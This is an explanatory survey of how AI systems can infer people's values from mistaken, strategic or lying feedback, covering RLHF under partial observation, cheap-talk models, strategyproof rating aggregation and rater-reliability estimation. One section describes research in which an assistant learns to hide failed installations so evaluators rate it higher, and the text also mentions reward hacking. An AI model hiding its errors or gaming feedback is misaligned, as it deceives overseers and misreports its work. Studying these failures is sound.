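The assistant is uncertain about two of the person's values. It gives a probability of 0.5 that they care about keeping the originals. It gives a probability of 0.8 that deleting the duplicates would be good for them, since most people would like the space but some want a backup. The person correctly judges whatever act they have in mind 90% of the time. What the assistant should learn depends on what it thinks they had in mind:

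| The assistant's interpretation | Deleting the duplicates is good | The person cares about the originals |
|---|---|---|
| before the "stop" | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| the person knows that the files are duplicates | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| the person is confused, so the "stop" means nothing | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| the person thinks that the files are originals | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The last interpretation is the right one. Someone who objects to losing what they believe are originals gives strong evidence that the originals matter to them, and an assistant that dismisses the objection as confusion will miss this. That could do harm the next time it proposes to delete something that has no copy. A good model of confusion therefore treats the objection as evidence about the question the person thought they were answering, which was whether to delete the originals.

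The "stop" may still be weak evidence about the duplicates, because people who treasure their originals are probably more likely to want backups. If 30% of them want backups, compared with 10% of everyone else, the "stop" lowers the probability that deleting the duplicates is good from 0.80 to 0.72.

The assistant will rarely be certain what the person believes. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.7 that they have mistaken the duplicates for originals, and again treats the two values as independent. The "stop" then moves its estimates to 0.71 for the duplicates and 0.83 for the originals. It also raises the probability of a mistake from 0.7 to 0.82, because someone who thinks the files are originals would object half the time, while someone who knows they are duplicates would object only 26% of the time. As in the shelf example, disagreement makes the person look less reliable. An assistant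 should therefore be wary of relying on a supposed false belief when it could check by asking what the person thinks the files are.

A false belief is more misleading when it causes repeated objections. Suppose the person objects to deleting ten batches of duplicates, each time because of the same false belief. An assistant that treats the objections as independent judgments with 80% accuracy counts one mistake ten times, and reaches odds of about 260,000 to 1 that deleting duplicates is bad.

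*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an earlier case in which a simulated robot hand was being trained to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding it. Lang and Forré propose treating the approval as a response to what the evaluators thought they saw. The robot would then correctly learn that people want it to grasp the ball rather than hover in front of the camera.

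### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators are especially likely to hold false beliefs when a system does much of its work out of sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies what RLHF learns from evaluators who see only part of what the system does. Earlier theory assumed that evaluators see everything. If they do, unlimited comparisons from a noisily rational evaluator are enough to find the best behaviour, because how often the evaluator prefers one outcome to another reveals how much better it is.

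Lang and colleagues still assume that the evaluator is noisily rational, but they apply the assumption to what the evaluator believes. The evaluator makes some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and rates the expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF leaves out this step, so it trains a system to do whatever looks best to the evaluator.

The main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees a blank log cannot tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failed installation. Invented numbers show how training goes wrong. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, a success is worth +3, a failure −5, and leaving the computer alone 0. The user can see a success, but when the log is blank they assume a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so they value a blank log at −0.5.

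| What the assistant does | Real average value | Average value as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the computer alone | 0 | −0.5 |
| tries to install, and shows any error | −1 | −1 |
| tries to install, and hides any error | −1 | 1.25 |

The user strongly disapproves of failed installations, but only when they can see the failure. Training on the user's ratings therefore favours an assistant that hides its errors, although doing nothing would be better.

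This can happen even to a careful user. A 10% suspicion of failure may be reasonable for a typical assistant, but after this training every blank log means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaves would give feedback that was correct on average, even without seeing anything. Real evaluators, however, have to judge each case without knowing how training has changed the system.

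Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error, the amount by which an outcome looks better than it is, and an underestimation error, the amount by which it looks worse. In deceptive inflation, a system makes an outcome look better by increasing the overestimation error, as the installer does when it hides a failure. In overjustification, a system sacrifices some real performance to reduce the underestimation error. For example, it might produce long, cluttered logs so the user can see that everything went well.

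Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best is worse than the best possible behaviour. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. It does not require the evaluator to reason badly. Lang and colleagues regard noisy rationality as an optimistic assumption, since real people are likely to cause problems at least as serious.

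### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If an AI learns the wrong thing from evaluators' feedback because its training ignores their beliefs, the obvious remedy is to model those beliefs. Lang and colleagues found in small experiments that this could improve what the system learned. But even a perfect model of an evaluator's beliefs may not be enough to work out all of the evaluator's values.

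Suppose a user who sees a blank log always believes that one outcome is 90% likely and another 10% likely, and never sees either outcome in any other way. Their ratings then reveal only a weighted average of the values they place on the two outcomes. Every rating would be the same if they valued the likely outcome 1 point more and the unlikely one 9 points less. Lang and colleagues call the set of such undetectable changes the ambiguity. In some cases there is no ambiguity, and a system can learn the user's values from the feedback as well as it could if the user observed everything. In others, the ambiguity is so large that a system can fit the feedback perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly.

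This approach describes a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody could write down for a real person. Lang and Forré replace it with a list of features, which are higher-level properties that people notice and care about. A person's real evaluation of an outcome is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. The person's feedback is the same sum, but with the strengths they believe the features have. A system that knows those beliefs can work out from the feedback how much the person likes each feature, then use that to evaluate what really happened.

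The duplicate-files case needs only two features, "an original is gone" and "a duplicate is gone". If the person always mistakes duplicates for originals, their feedback concerns only the first feature, and no amount of it will show how they feel about losing duplicates. If they recognise a duplicate even once, the AI can learn the second value. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity of this kind remains. A model is complete if the beliefs people form across all observations span, in the linear-algebra sense, every combination of features that could really occur.

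Belief model covering is a proposed way to learn a person's values without a list of the features that person uses, which nobody has. A substitute model of the person's beliefs covers the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. If the substitute is also complete, it leads to the right values even though its features differ from the person's. This requires a linear translation from the substitute's features to the person's that agrees with what the person believes about each observation. For example, a model with separate features for "original photo gone" and "original document gone" could cover a person who uses a single feature for missing originals, because adding the two gives the person's feature.

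Covering lets an engineer include more features than the person uses, but each extra feature needs feedback that can determine its value. If the person's feedback never separates photos from documents, the richer model may be incomplete. Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, which might already contain most of the concepts people use. Their paper does not test this theoretical proposal on real feedback.

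### Disapproving because of what might happen next

People can see everything a system does and still judge it partly by what they expect it to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short route along a cliff edge or a long, safe one. The short route is better for a perfect driver but dangerous for a poor one, so a person's preference between the routes depends on how well they think the car can drive. Someone who says "stop" as the car turns towards the cliff may like the short route but doubt that the car can drive it safely.

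Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real feedback. They showed one group a video of a simulated car that obeyed traffic laws and overtook safely. Another group saw a car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious.

Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen the good driver. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people, excluded 113 who failed attention and quality checks, balanced the groups at 46 people each, and analysed only answers given with extreme confidence. The study is decent evidence that beliefs about ability can change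 preferences, but weak evidence of how much they do so in ordinary rating work.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about a system's known limitations, and their simulations mostly support this. When a simulated agent moved at random half the time, preferences from evaluators who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 from evaluators who assumed it was flawless. The agent trained on the second group's preferences learned to walk close to a cliff and often fell off. But when the agent moved at random only 10% of the time, preferences from evaluators who assumed it was flawless led to better results than preferences from those with the correct belief, 3.11 compared with 1.47.

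Expectations can also change what a low rating means. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a learner based on how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore interpret a punishment as a comparison between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. On this reading, a poor rating for a very capable assistant might mean only that the person expected better. The same act from a weaker assistant might earn praise, even though the person values the result equally in both cases.

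### What mistakes can reveal

Over many verdicts, a person who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who is always right, though a single verdict from them is often less informative. An always-right person says "stop" every time to an act worth −0.5 and every time to an act worth −2, so an assistant can't learn from their verdicts which act is worse. A noisily rational person with β = 1 stops the first act 62% of the time and the second 88% of the time. They make fewer mistakes when they care more, and an assistant that knows this can work out the difference in value from how often they stop each act.

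In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how far this holds for other kinds of error, using simulated people whose true values they knew. Each simulated person planned with the Bellman equation, the standard rule for valuing a choice by its immediate reward plus what can follow from it. They created each bias by changing one part of the rule. For example, inflating the chance of good outcomes produced an optimist, and giving less weight to future rewards produced a short-sighted person.

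Chan and colleagues tested these people in 20 small random environments, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible sets of values. An observer who knew the exact bias watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and used Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the person's values. Given enough steps, every bias but one had at least one strength that made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses modelled on prospect theory. With 30 steps, a fairly strong optimism bias was the most informative. These results are for the best strength of each bias, and many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

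A driving simulation shows how errors can help an observer infer what someone values. The simulated driver had to merge into traffic and had one of four sets of values, which differed in how much speed mattered. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their values. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged normally otherwise. The observer initially gave the true values a 25% probability, and watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead barely changed this. Watching the driver who planned three steps ahead raised it to a geometric average of about 50%. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though they did not test this with real people.

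*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about people who are still finding out what they want. What a system can learn from such a person's choices depends on how the person is assumed to improve. In the paper's example, a recommendation system watches someone try different types of film before discovering that they like thrillers most. The model treats the person's tastes as fixed. The person experiences how good each choice was, while the system sees only the choice.

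One version assumes only that the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero. The system can then learn which option is best by predicting that the person's latest choice is their favourite, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it cannot reliably learn anything more. Someone who settles on thrillers and never watches anything else might detest comedies or like them almost as much. Similarly, a person who has learned to refuse an act every time has shown that refusing is better for them, but not whether the act is a nuisance or a catastrophe.

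The other version assumes that the person remains noisily rational, with a known β, and that their estimate of their own tastes becomes accurate. Occasional comedies then show how much they like comedies, and the system can estimate the value of every option with shrinking error. This is a strong assumption, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit, because the person's estimates must eventually become perfect. Neither version covers someone whose tastes change, or who never learns how an act they stopped would have turned out.

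### When a wrong model is worse than none

All of these gains require the observer to know what kind of mistakes the person makes. Chan and colleagues also tested an observer that wrongly modelled every biased person as noisily rational with β = 10. Its inferences were much worse, and in some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its original beliefs. Using the wrong model affected inference far more than which bias the person had.

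In one of their grid environments, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to reach a larger one. An observer that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the person values the small reward almost as much as the larger one. Each similar journey would strengthen this conclusion, as each objection to deleting duplicates did, because the model attributes the repeated choice to the person's values. An observer that had learned nothing would at least still be uncertain. Jeon and colleagues similarly warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person may infer worse goals than a designer could have written by hand.

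The observer can avoid this without a perfect model. In many of the simulations, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to beat the noisy-rationality assumption. When Chan and colleagues gave the observer the wrong mathematical form of short-sightedness, it still did better than an observer that assumed none. An assistant that knows people tend to mistake duplicates for originals may learn a good deal from their objections without knowing exactly how often they make that mistake. But somebody has to identify the type of bias first, and it is harder to say whether a machine can learn that from behaviour. Lang and colleagues add that in some situations standard RLHF would not produce good results with any model of the human evaluator, so the evaluator has to see more of what happened.

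## Allowing for lies and strategic feedback

Someone who mistakes duplicate files for originals will make the same mistake whether an assistant obeys their verdicts, ignores them or takes them to mean the opposite. A liar, however, gives whichever verdict they expect will get the assistant to do what they want. If the assistant changes how it responds, the liar has a reason to change their verdicts, and an error model based on the past ones may no longer hold.

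### Reversing a liar's verdicts

In the shelf example, the assistant was 80% sure that clearing the papers was good. If an honest person who is right 90% of the time says "stop", that probability falls to 31%. It also falls to 31% if a known liar who reverses 90% of their verdicts says "go ahead". The two people are equally informative, as long as the assistant knows which is which and reverses the liar's answers. Someone who lies at random half the time gives the assistant no information.

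Reversal works only while the liar doesn't adapt to it. Explaining why requires a liar with a motive, which the shelf example lacked. People whose assistant serves only them usually do best by telling it what they want. So suppose the assistant serves the owner of the papers but hears from a flatmate. The flatmate knows whether clearing the shelf would be good for the owner and wants whatever is worse for the owner. As before, a good act is worth +1 to the owner and a bad one −2.

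| What the flatmate says | What the assistant does | Owner's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| the opposite of the truth | believes it | −0.4 |
| the opposite of the truth | reverses it | 0.8 |
| the truth | reverses it | −0.4 |
| anything | ignores it and clears the shelf | 0.4 |

Once the assistant starts reversing the flatmate's feedback, the flatmate can do just as much damage by telling the truth. If the assistant then starts believing the flatmate, the flatmate goes back to lying. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Wolitzky, 2024), gives the general result that when two sides have exactly opposed interests, both do as well in every equilibrium as they would if the messages meant nothing. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. The assistant should therefore ignore the flatmate and rely on what it already believed.

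### What people with partly shared interests can communicate

Most people who mislead an assistant still share some goals with the people it serves. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver who responds to the sender's message with an action that affects them both. It proves that in equilibrium the sender divides the possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

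Suppose an assistant controls the heating in a shared office, on a scale from 0 to 1. One worker knows which setting is best for the group but would prefer it 0.1 warmer. The assistant aims to choose the group's best setting, and at first considers every value equally likely. If it takes the worker's reports at face value, the worker will add 0.1 to the true number, and if it subtracts 0.1 to correct for this, the worker will add 0.2.

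But the worker can credibly say "cool" or "warm". Suppose they say "cool" when the group's best setting is below 0.3 and "warm" otherwise. The assistant then chooses the middle of the range each word indicates, 0.15 for "cool" and 0.65 for "warm". When the group's best setting is exactly 0.3, the worker wants 0.4, halfway between those two choices. When the group's best setting is below 0.3, they prefer the result of saying "cool", and when it is above 0.3, the result of saying "warm", so they have no reason to lie. The average squared error falls from 0.083 with no message to 0.031.

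The closer the worker's interests are to the group's, the more they can credibly communicate. If they wanted the office only 0.05 warmer, three different messages could be credible, and at 0.01 there could be seven. At 0.25 or more, nothing they said would be informative. Similarly, a rating out of 100 from someone with a moderate stake in the outcome may only be worth treating as "low" or "high".

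People with a strong stake in one question may have none in another. Wolitzky describes a seller who profits equally from selling either of two goods. The seller always wants a sale, so the buyer learns nothing from being told to buy something, but the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better. In the example, advice on which good to buy raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides benefit. Similarly, a flatmate who objects to every plan to tidy up might still say truthfully which of two shelves matters more. Wolitzky warns that such results may be fragile, because even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine the seller's advice.

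All of these models assume that lying costs nothing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places that assumption at one end of a continuum, with models where people can withhold information but cannot lie at the other. Many people dislike lying or fear being caught, so an assistant may learn more from them than the heating example suggests.

### Politeness, secrecy and teaching

People also say things they don't mean for reasons that have little to do with conflicting interests. A polite person might say "stop" to only 60% of bad acts and 2% of good ones. Their approval is weak evidence, raising the probability that clearing the shelf is good only from 0.8 to 0.91. But they are 30 times as likely to say "stop" to a bad act as to a good one, so a "stop" from them lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.12. An assistant that treats polite people as generally unreliable will give their objections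 too little weight.

People who hide a preference are usually worried about who will find out, like the employees who say they are happy whenever their manager is in the room. Their answers depend more on who is listening than on how the assistant will use the information, so they might answer differently in private.

People can also exaggerate in order to teach. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, describe parents who give a two-year-old candy for using the toilet. The parents hope he will conclude that using the toilet is right, not just a good way to get candy. A learner that treats feedback as communication uses Bayes' rule to infer which behaviour the teacher has in mind, whereas one that takes feedback literally tries to collect as much reward as possible.

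The two kinds of learner may behave very differently when they can return to where they started. Suppose a dog's owner gives it a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. A dog that understands the biscuits as a signal goes into the house, while one that maximises biscuits walks back and forth along the path forever, like the vacuum robot that dumps dirt so it can clean it up again.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested which kind of learner people expect. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house while keeping out of a garden. After each step, participants could respond with anything from a mild shock to a few treats. Thirty-six gave more reward than punishment over a six-step loop back to the dog's starting point. Only one gave feedback that suits a reward maximiser. Yet 92% of participants said a dog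 would prefer two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise to nothing at all, so the rest had not simply overlooked what dogs like.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog seemed to improve but walked the loop on the last day, and 24 of the 37 still rewarded it overall. Ho and colleagues later had people teach learning algorithms that responded to their feedback, and found the same strong tendency to use rewards as signals.

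If an AI interprets such feedback literally, it will learn that the person values walking on the path, when they only want the dog in the house. It may also treat a harsh punishment as a measure of harm when the person was only trying to make the lesson clear. But an AI that treats feedback as communication can still misunderstand it. In the first experiment, 17 people mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, while another 17 rewarded any step that kept the dog on the path, even one that led away from the house. The tasks were simple and involved virtual dogs, and people may teach a chatbot differently.

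### Raters who want more influence

When many people train one system, each may gain by misreporting what they want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, restated here in everyday terms. One rater cares only that a chatbot's answers are brief, and another cares only that they are friendly. The developer wants the style with the highest total value to the two raters.

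| | Value to the brevity rater | Value to the friendliness rater | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Style B | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

If both raters are honest, the developer chooses style A. But suppose the first rater pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like brevity. Their reported value for style A falls to 0, which lowers that style's reported total to 1/2, so the developer chooses style B. The first rater gains 1/4 and the second loses 1/2.

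Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that one strategic rater can make an existing method choose an almost worthless policy, no matter how many other raters are honest. The rater claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody cares about but that accompanies something the rater wants slightly. The system then sacrifices what everyone else wants for a tiny benefit to that rater.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Requiring this property removes the incentive to lie, but it can limit how much benefit the method guarantees. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with ten raters cannot guarantee more than a tenth of the best possible average benefit. Their proof relies on a classic theorem that if no voter can gain by lying about their preferences, the voting rule must either follow one fixed voter, choose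 between two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds.

To get better results, their own method leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's values separately, then takes the median for each feature instead of the average. If five raters value a feature at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the fourth claims to value it at 100, the average rises from 3 to 22.2 but the median stays at 3. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method then considers a range of plausible medians and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

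This works only if the system can adjust each feature independently, for example by making answers briefer without making them less friendly. The choice between styles A and B violates that assumption. Each rater must also compare a wide enough range of behaviour for the method to estimate their values well. Under these conditions, the limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks as they make more comparisons, and halving it takes about four times as many.

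Using the median loses some accuracy even when everyone is honest. The median can differ from the average, and recruiting more raters shrinks this difference, but collecting more comparisons from the same raters does not remove it. The guarantee also multiplies the error from estimating people's values by the number of raters, even if they all want the same thing. The median ignores how strong people's preferences are, so three people with a mild preference can outweigh two who would be badly harmed.

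*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about standard RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons without estimating each person's values. It shows that RLHF has the same average effect on people as picking a rater at random for each question and following their choice. If raters always choose the option they prefer, lying gains them nothing, because a false answer can only move the result away from what they want. If their honest choices are noisy, however, they have an incentive to exaggerate. Someone who slightly prefers an answer might choose it 60% of the time when honest, but could gain influence by choosing it every time.

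This result is compatible with the work of Kleine Buening and colleagues. The result assumes that the questions in training match those in use, and that the model gives each answer in proportion to its support. The methods they criticise instead search for the single policy with the best overall score, so a rater can gain more by making a rival option look terrible.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also study methods designed to resist lying, such as letting a randomly chosen person decide or holding a vote on each question. In the worst case, these methods can lose almost all of the possible benefit because they ignore a small group's intense preferences. The loss was limited in four datasets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Neither paper measured how often real raters lie.

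A developer could also give raters a reason to be honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions payment schemes that reward truthful opinions even when nobody can check them immediately, though Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many cases. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) instead reduces the influence of raters whose past feedback proved inaccurate, so honesty becomes the best way to keep influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) applies a similar idea to crowd workers. Both approaches need a later result to check the feedback against, which an assistant may not have when one person says "stop" about their own papers.

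Some people may corrupt feedback simply to damage a system. Researchers usually assume that an attacker controls a certain fraction of the data, and they try to limit the harm. Better incentives would not help much against someone who wants the system to fail.

### Lies as evidence about values

A lie can also reveal something about a person's values if an observer can detect it. In the essay *Using lying to detect human values* (2018), Stuart Armstrong starts from his own result that behaviour alone cannot reveal an irrational person's values. Yet people sometimes claim values they obviously lack, and their hesitation and facial expressions show that they are lying. Armstrong found it puzzling that lying about values produces any signs, because nobody else can check a person's values.

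He thinks this is because people have a mental model of their own values, which makes those values feel like facts. Lying about values therefore triggers the same reactions as lying about facts. He suggests training an AI to detect lies about facts, where someone can check the truth, then using the AI on what people say about their values.

A good lie detector could help a great deal. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the person in the shelf example is honest and always right, and a 0.2 probability that they reverse every verdict. Without a detector, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.5 that clearing the shelf is good after hearing "stop". If a detector catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest statements, that probability rises to 0.89 when the "stop" is flagged and falls to 0.18 when it isn't.

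These numbers depend on Armstrong's stated assumption that the detector works as well for values as for facts. This is hard to test because nobody has a reliable record of people's true values to check the detector against. His earlier result therefore still applies, but the proposal replaces a vague assumption about human error with a more specific one.

One reader objected that people who claim values they don't have often believe what they say. They think of themselves as kind or fond of animals, and don't notice when they act otherwise. A lie detector wouldn't flag such a claim, so the AI would become more confident in a false statement. This seems to be the most serious problem with the proposal, because the AI needs to know whether the claim is accurate, and the detector would only measure whether the person is sincere. Liars could also adapt to the detector, and it would have no facial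 expression to analyze when someone types "stop".

### The cost of suspicion

An AI that expects lies will also discount honest objections. Suppose the person is honest and right 90% of the time, but the assistant suspects that they might be a liar who is wrong 90% of the time. The more it suspects this, the less their "stop" changes its mind:

| Suspected probability of lying | Probability that the act is good after "stop" |
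|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |

At 0.3, the assistant would expect a small gain from clearing the shelf despite the objection. But the person is honest, so the assistant would lose 1.08 on average each time it overruled them.

Removing suspicious feedback can also exclude honest raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings do not express a real preference, even though the raters aren't lying. People may have no opinion on a question, or form one on the spot from its wording. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent ratings tended to lean in particular directions, so a lean alone doesn't show that a rater is lying. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's judgement of what was harmful. A developer who treats inconsistency as a sign of dishonesty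 could therefore change what a system learns about harm even if none of the removed raters lied.

Suspicion can also make feedback less informative. Wolitzky notes that models of this kind always have an equilibrium in which the sender's messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them. People have no reason to object carefully if an assistant ignores their objections, and if it only discounts them, honest people may exaggerate to be taken seriously.

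Sometimes an assistant does better by committing in advance to do what people ask. Suppose the office assistant promises to use whatever setting the worker requests. The worker will ask for 0.1 more than the group's ideal, giving an average squared error of about 0.01. That is about a third of the 0.031 that remained when the worker could credibly say only "cool" or "warm". The worker is better off too, because they get the setting they want. But if they wanted the office 0.4 warmer than the group did, the assistant would do better to ignore their request.

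## Finding out how reliable the person is

An assistant that suspects an honest person will discount useful disapproval, so it should test its suspicion where it can. It can ask the same question again, compare the person with other people, or ask questions whose answers it already knows. These checks catch different kinds of error, but some errors get past all three.

### Asking again

Suppose the assistant that wants to clear the shelf asks five times, and the person says "stop" every time. If the answers are independent, someone who answers by coin flip would say "stop" all five times with probability 1 in 32. An always-right person would do so whenever clearing the shelf is bad. The liar in the example, who reverses 90% of their verdicts, would do so 59% of the time when clearing the shelf is good.

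| | Always right | Confused | Lying | Clearing the shelf is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before asking | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| after one "stop" | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| after five | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| after twenty | 0.91 | under 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| after twenty, if the liar reverses every verdict | 0.56 | under 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

After five objections, the assistant can almost rule out confusion, but lying is three times as probable as it was at the start, because a liar who likes the act objects nearly as consistently as an honest person who dislikes it. After twenty objections, lying is unlikely, but only because this liar would have failed to object at least once by then. If the liar reverses every verdict, the odds between honesty and lying stay at 5 to 4 however often the assistant asks.

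Repeating the question also won't correct a fixed false belief, such as the belief that the assistant means to shred the papers. The assistant would learn more by describing the plan in different words.

Real answers are rarely independent either. If a person repeats a remembered answer out of consistency or irritation, the assistant still has only one piece of evidence, so it should keep using the numbers in the second row.

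Asking about many different acts separates the three types better, because the assistant expects them to object at different rates (20%, 50% and 74%). But those rates depend on its belief that 80% of its plans are good. If only 30% are good, an honest and perfectly accurate person will object to 70% of them, and the assistant will mistake that person for the liar.

### Comparing people

Asking a second person can provide independent evidence that asking the same person again does not. If one person who is right 80% of the time objects, the probability that clearing the shelf is good falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If a second person, who is equally accurate and makes independent errors, also objects, it falls to 0.2. If both relied on the same misleading label, the second objection leaves it at 0.5. An assistant that initially thinks these two cases are equally likely should end at 0.4.

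You can't tell how accurate two people are from how often they agree. Two independent people who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions, but so do two who are each right 20% of the time, or one who is always right and one who is right 68% of the time. Three people give three rates of agreement, one for each pair, and these are enough to work out all three accuracies if the errors are independent and equally common on good and bad acts.

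Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, turned this idea into a general method. They were concerned with patient records, where the recorded answers contain errors and nobody has the true ones to compare them with. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label video snippets by how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated the viewer seemed, describes it as a loop:

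1. Estimate the most likely answer to each question from everyone's responses, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those answers as correct and compute each person's error rate.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to people with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds has passed.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each judge 20 plans as good or bad. All three agree on 12. Cal disagrees with the other two on five plans, Ben on two and Ana on one. For simplicity, assume that good and bad plans are equally common and that each person misjudges both kinds equally often.

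If the majority verdict is taken as correct, Ana is right on 19 plans, Ben on 18 and Cal on 15. Ana's accuracy of 95% gives her verdicts a likelihood ratio of 19, while Ben's have a ratio of 9 and Cal's a ratio of 3. Ben's and Cal's ratios multiply to 27, so the odds are 27 to 19 against Ana on the plan where she disagreed with both of them, and she has a 41% chance of being right. The next round counts that plan as 0.41 of a correct answer for her, which changes everyone's error rate slightly, and the process continues.

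| | Ana's accuracy | Ben's accuracy | Cal's accuracy | Chance that Ana was right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first round | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0.41 |
| second round | 95% | 89% | 72% | 0.49 |
| third round | 96% | 88% | 71% | 0.53 |
| final estimate | 98% | 86% | 71% | 0.79 |

The method's first estimates followed the majority, but its final estimates went against it, even though nobody supplied a correct answer. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and it needs many rounds here. Twenty plans are also far too few to make a figure of 98% reliable.

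The same data fit equally well if the accuracies are 2%, 14% and 29% and every answer is reversed. The loop avoids that solution only because it starts from the majority vote, so it relies on most raters being better than chance. Hosseini and colleagues' method for spotting raters whose judgements should be read in reverse relied on the same assumption.

According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody in 1979 knew when the method would recover the true error rates. Later proofs covered special cases, such as yes-or-no questions that every rater answers. More general proofs rely on how often three raters give each combination of answers, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that estimating those frequencies reliably takes many responses.

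All of this assumes that people's errors are independent. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal are each right 80% of the time, but Ana and Ben get every opinion from the same source. Ana and Ben always agree with each other, and each agrees with Cal 68% of the time. The accuracies that best fit these agreement rates are 100% for Ana, 100% for Ben and 68% for Cal. The method overestimates Ana and Ben because they make the same errors, and it underestimates Cal, the only independent judge. Collecting more answers makes these estimates more certain without correcting them.

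*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists a further assumption, that each rater's behavior stays constant. The full model describes a rater by the probability of each verdict given each true answer, so it can represent a cautious person who objects to too many good acts. It cannot represent someone whose errors depend on the particular question, or a strategic rater who changes their answers when the system changes its response. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which partly fixes the first problem by modeling each question's difficulty as well as each rater's ability.

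### When disagreement is not error

These methods also assume that each question has one true answer. That assumption is reasonable when the question is whether a shelf holds the only copy of a will, but less reasonable when the question is whether the owner would mind losing it. When other people answer the second question, they may only be saying what they would want themselves.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested Dawid and Skene's model on two sets of safety ratings where people had real differences of opinion. The model treated the minority's disagreement as incompetence and became overconfident that items were "unsafe". Both datasets allowed only two answers, which made patterns of error harder to distinguish. The model might do better with richer ratings, but it would still assume that each item has a single true answer.

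The same assumption appears in methods that don't estimate anyone's error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a system that gives less weight to rewards on which human raters disagree, on the assumption that those rewards are more likely to be wrong. The experiments used simulated raters, so the results cannot show whether real people disagree because some of them are wrong or because their values differ.

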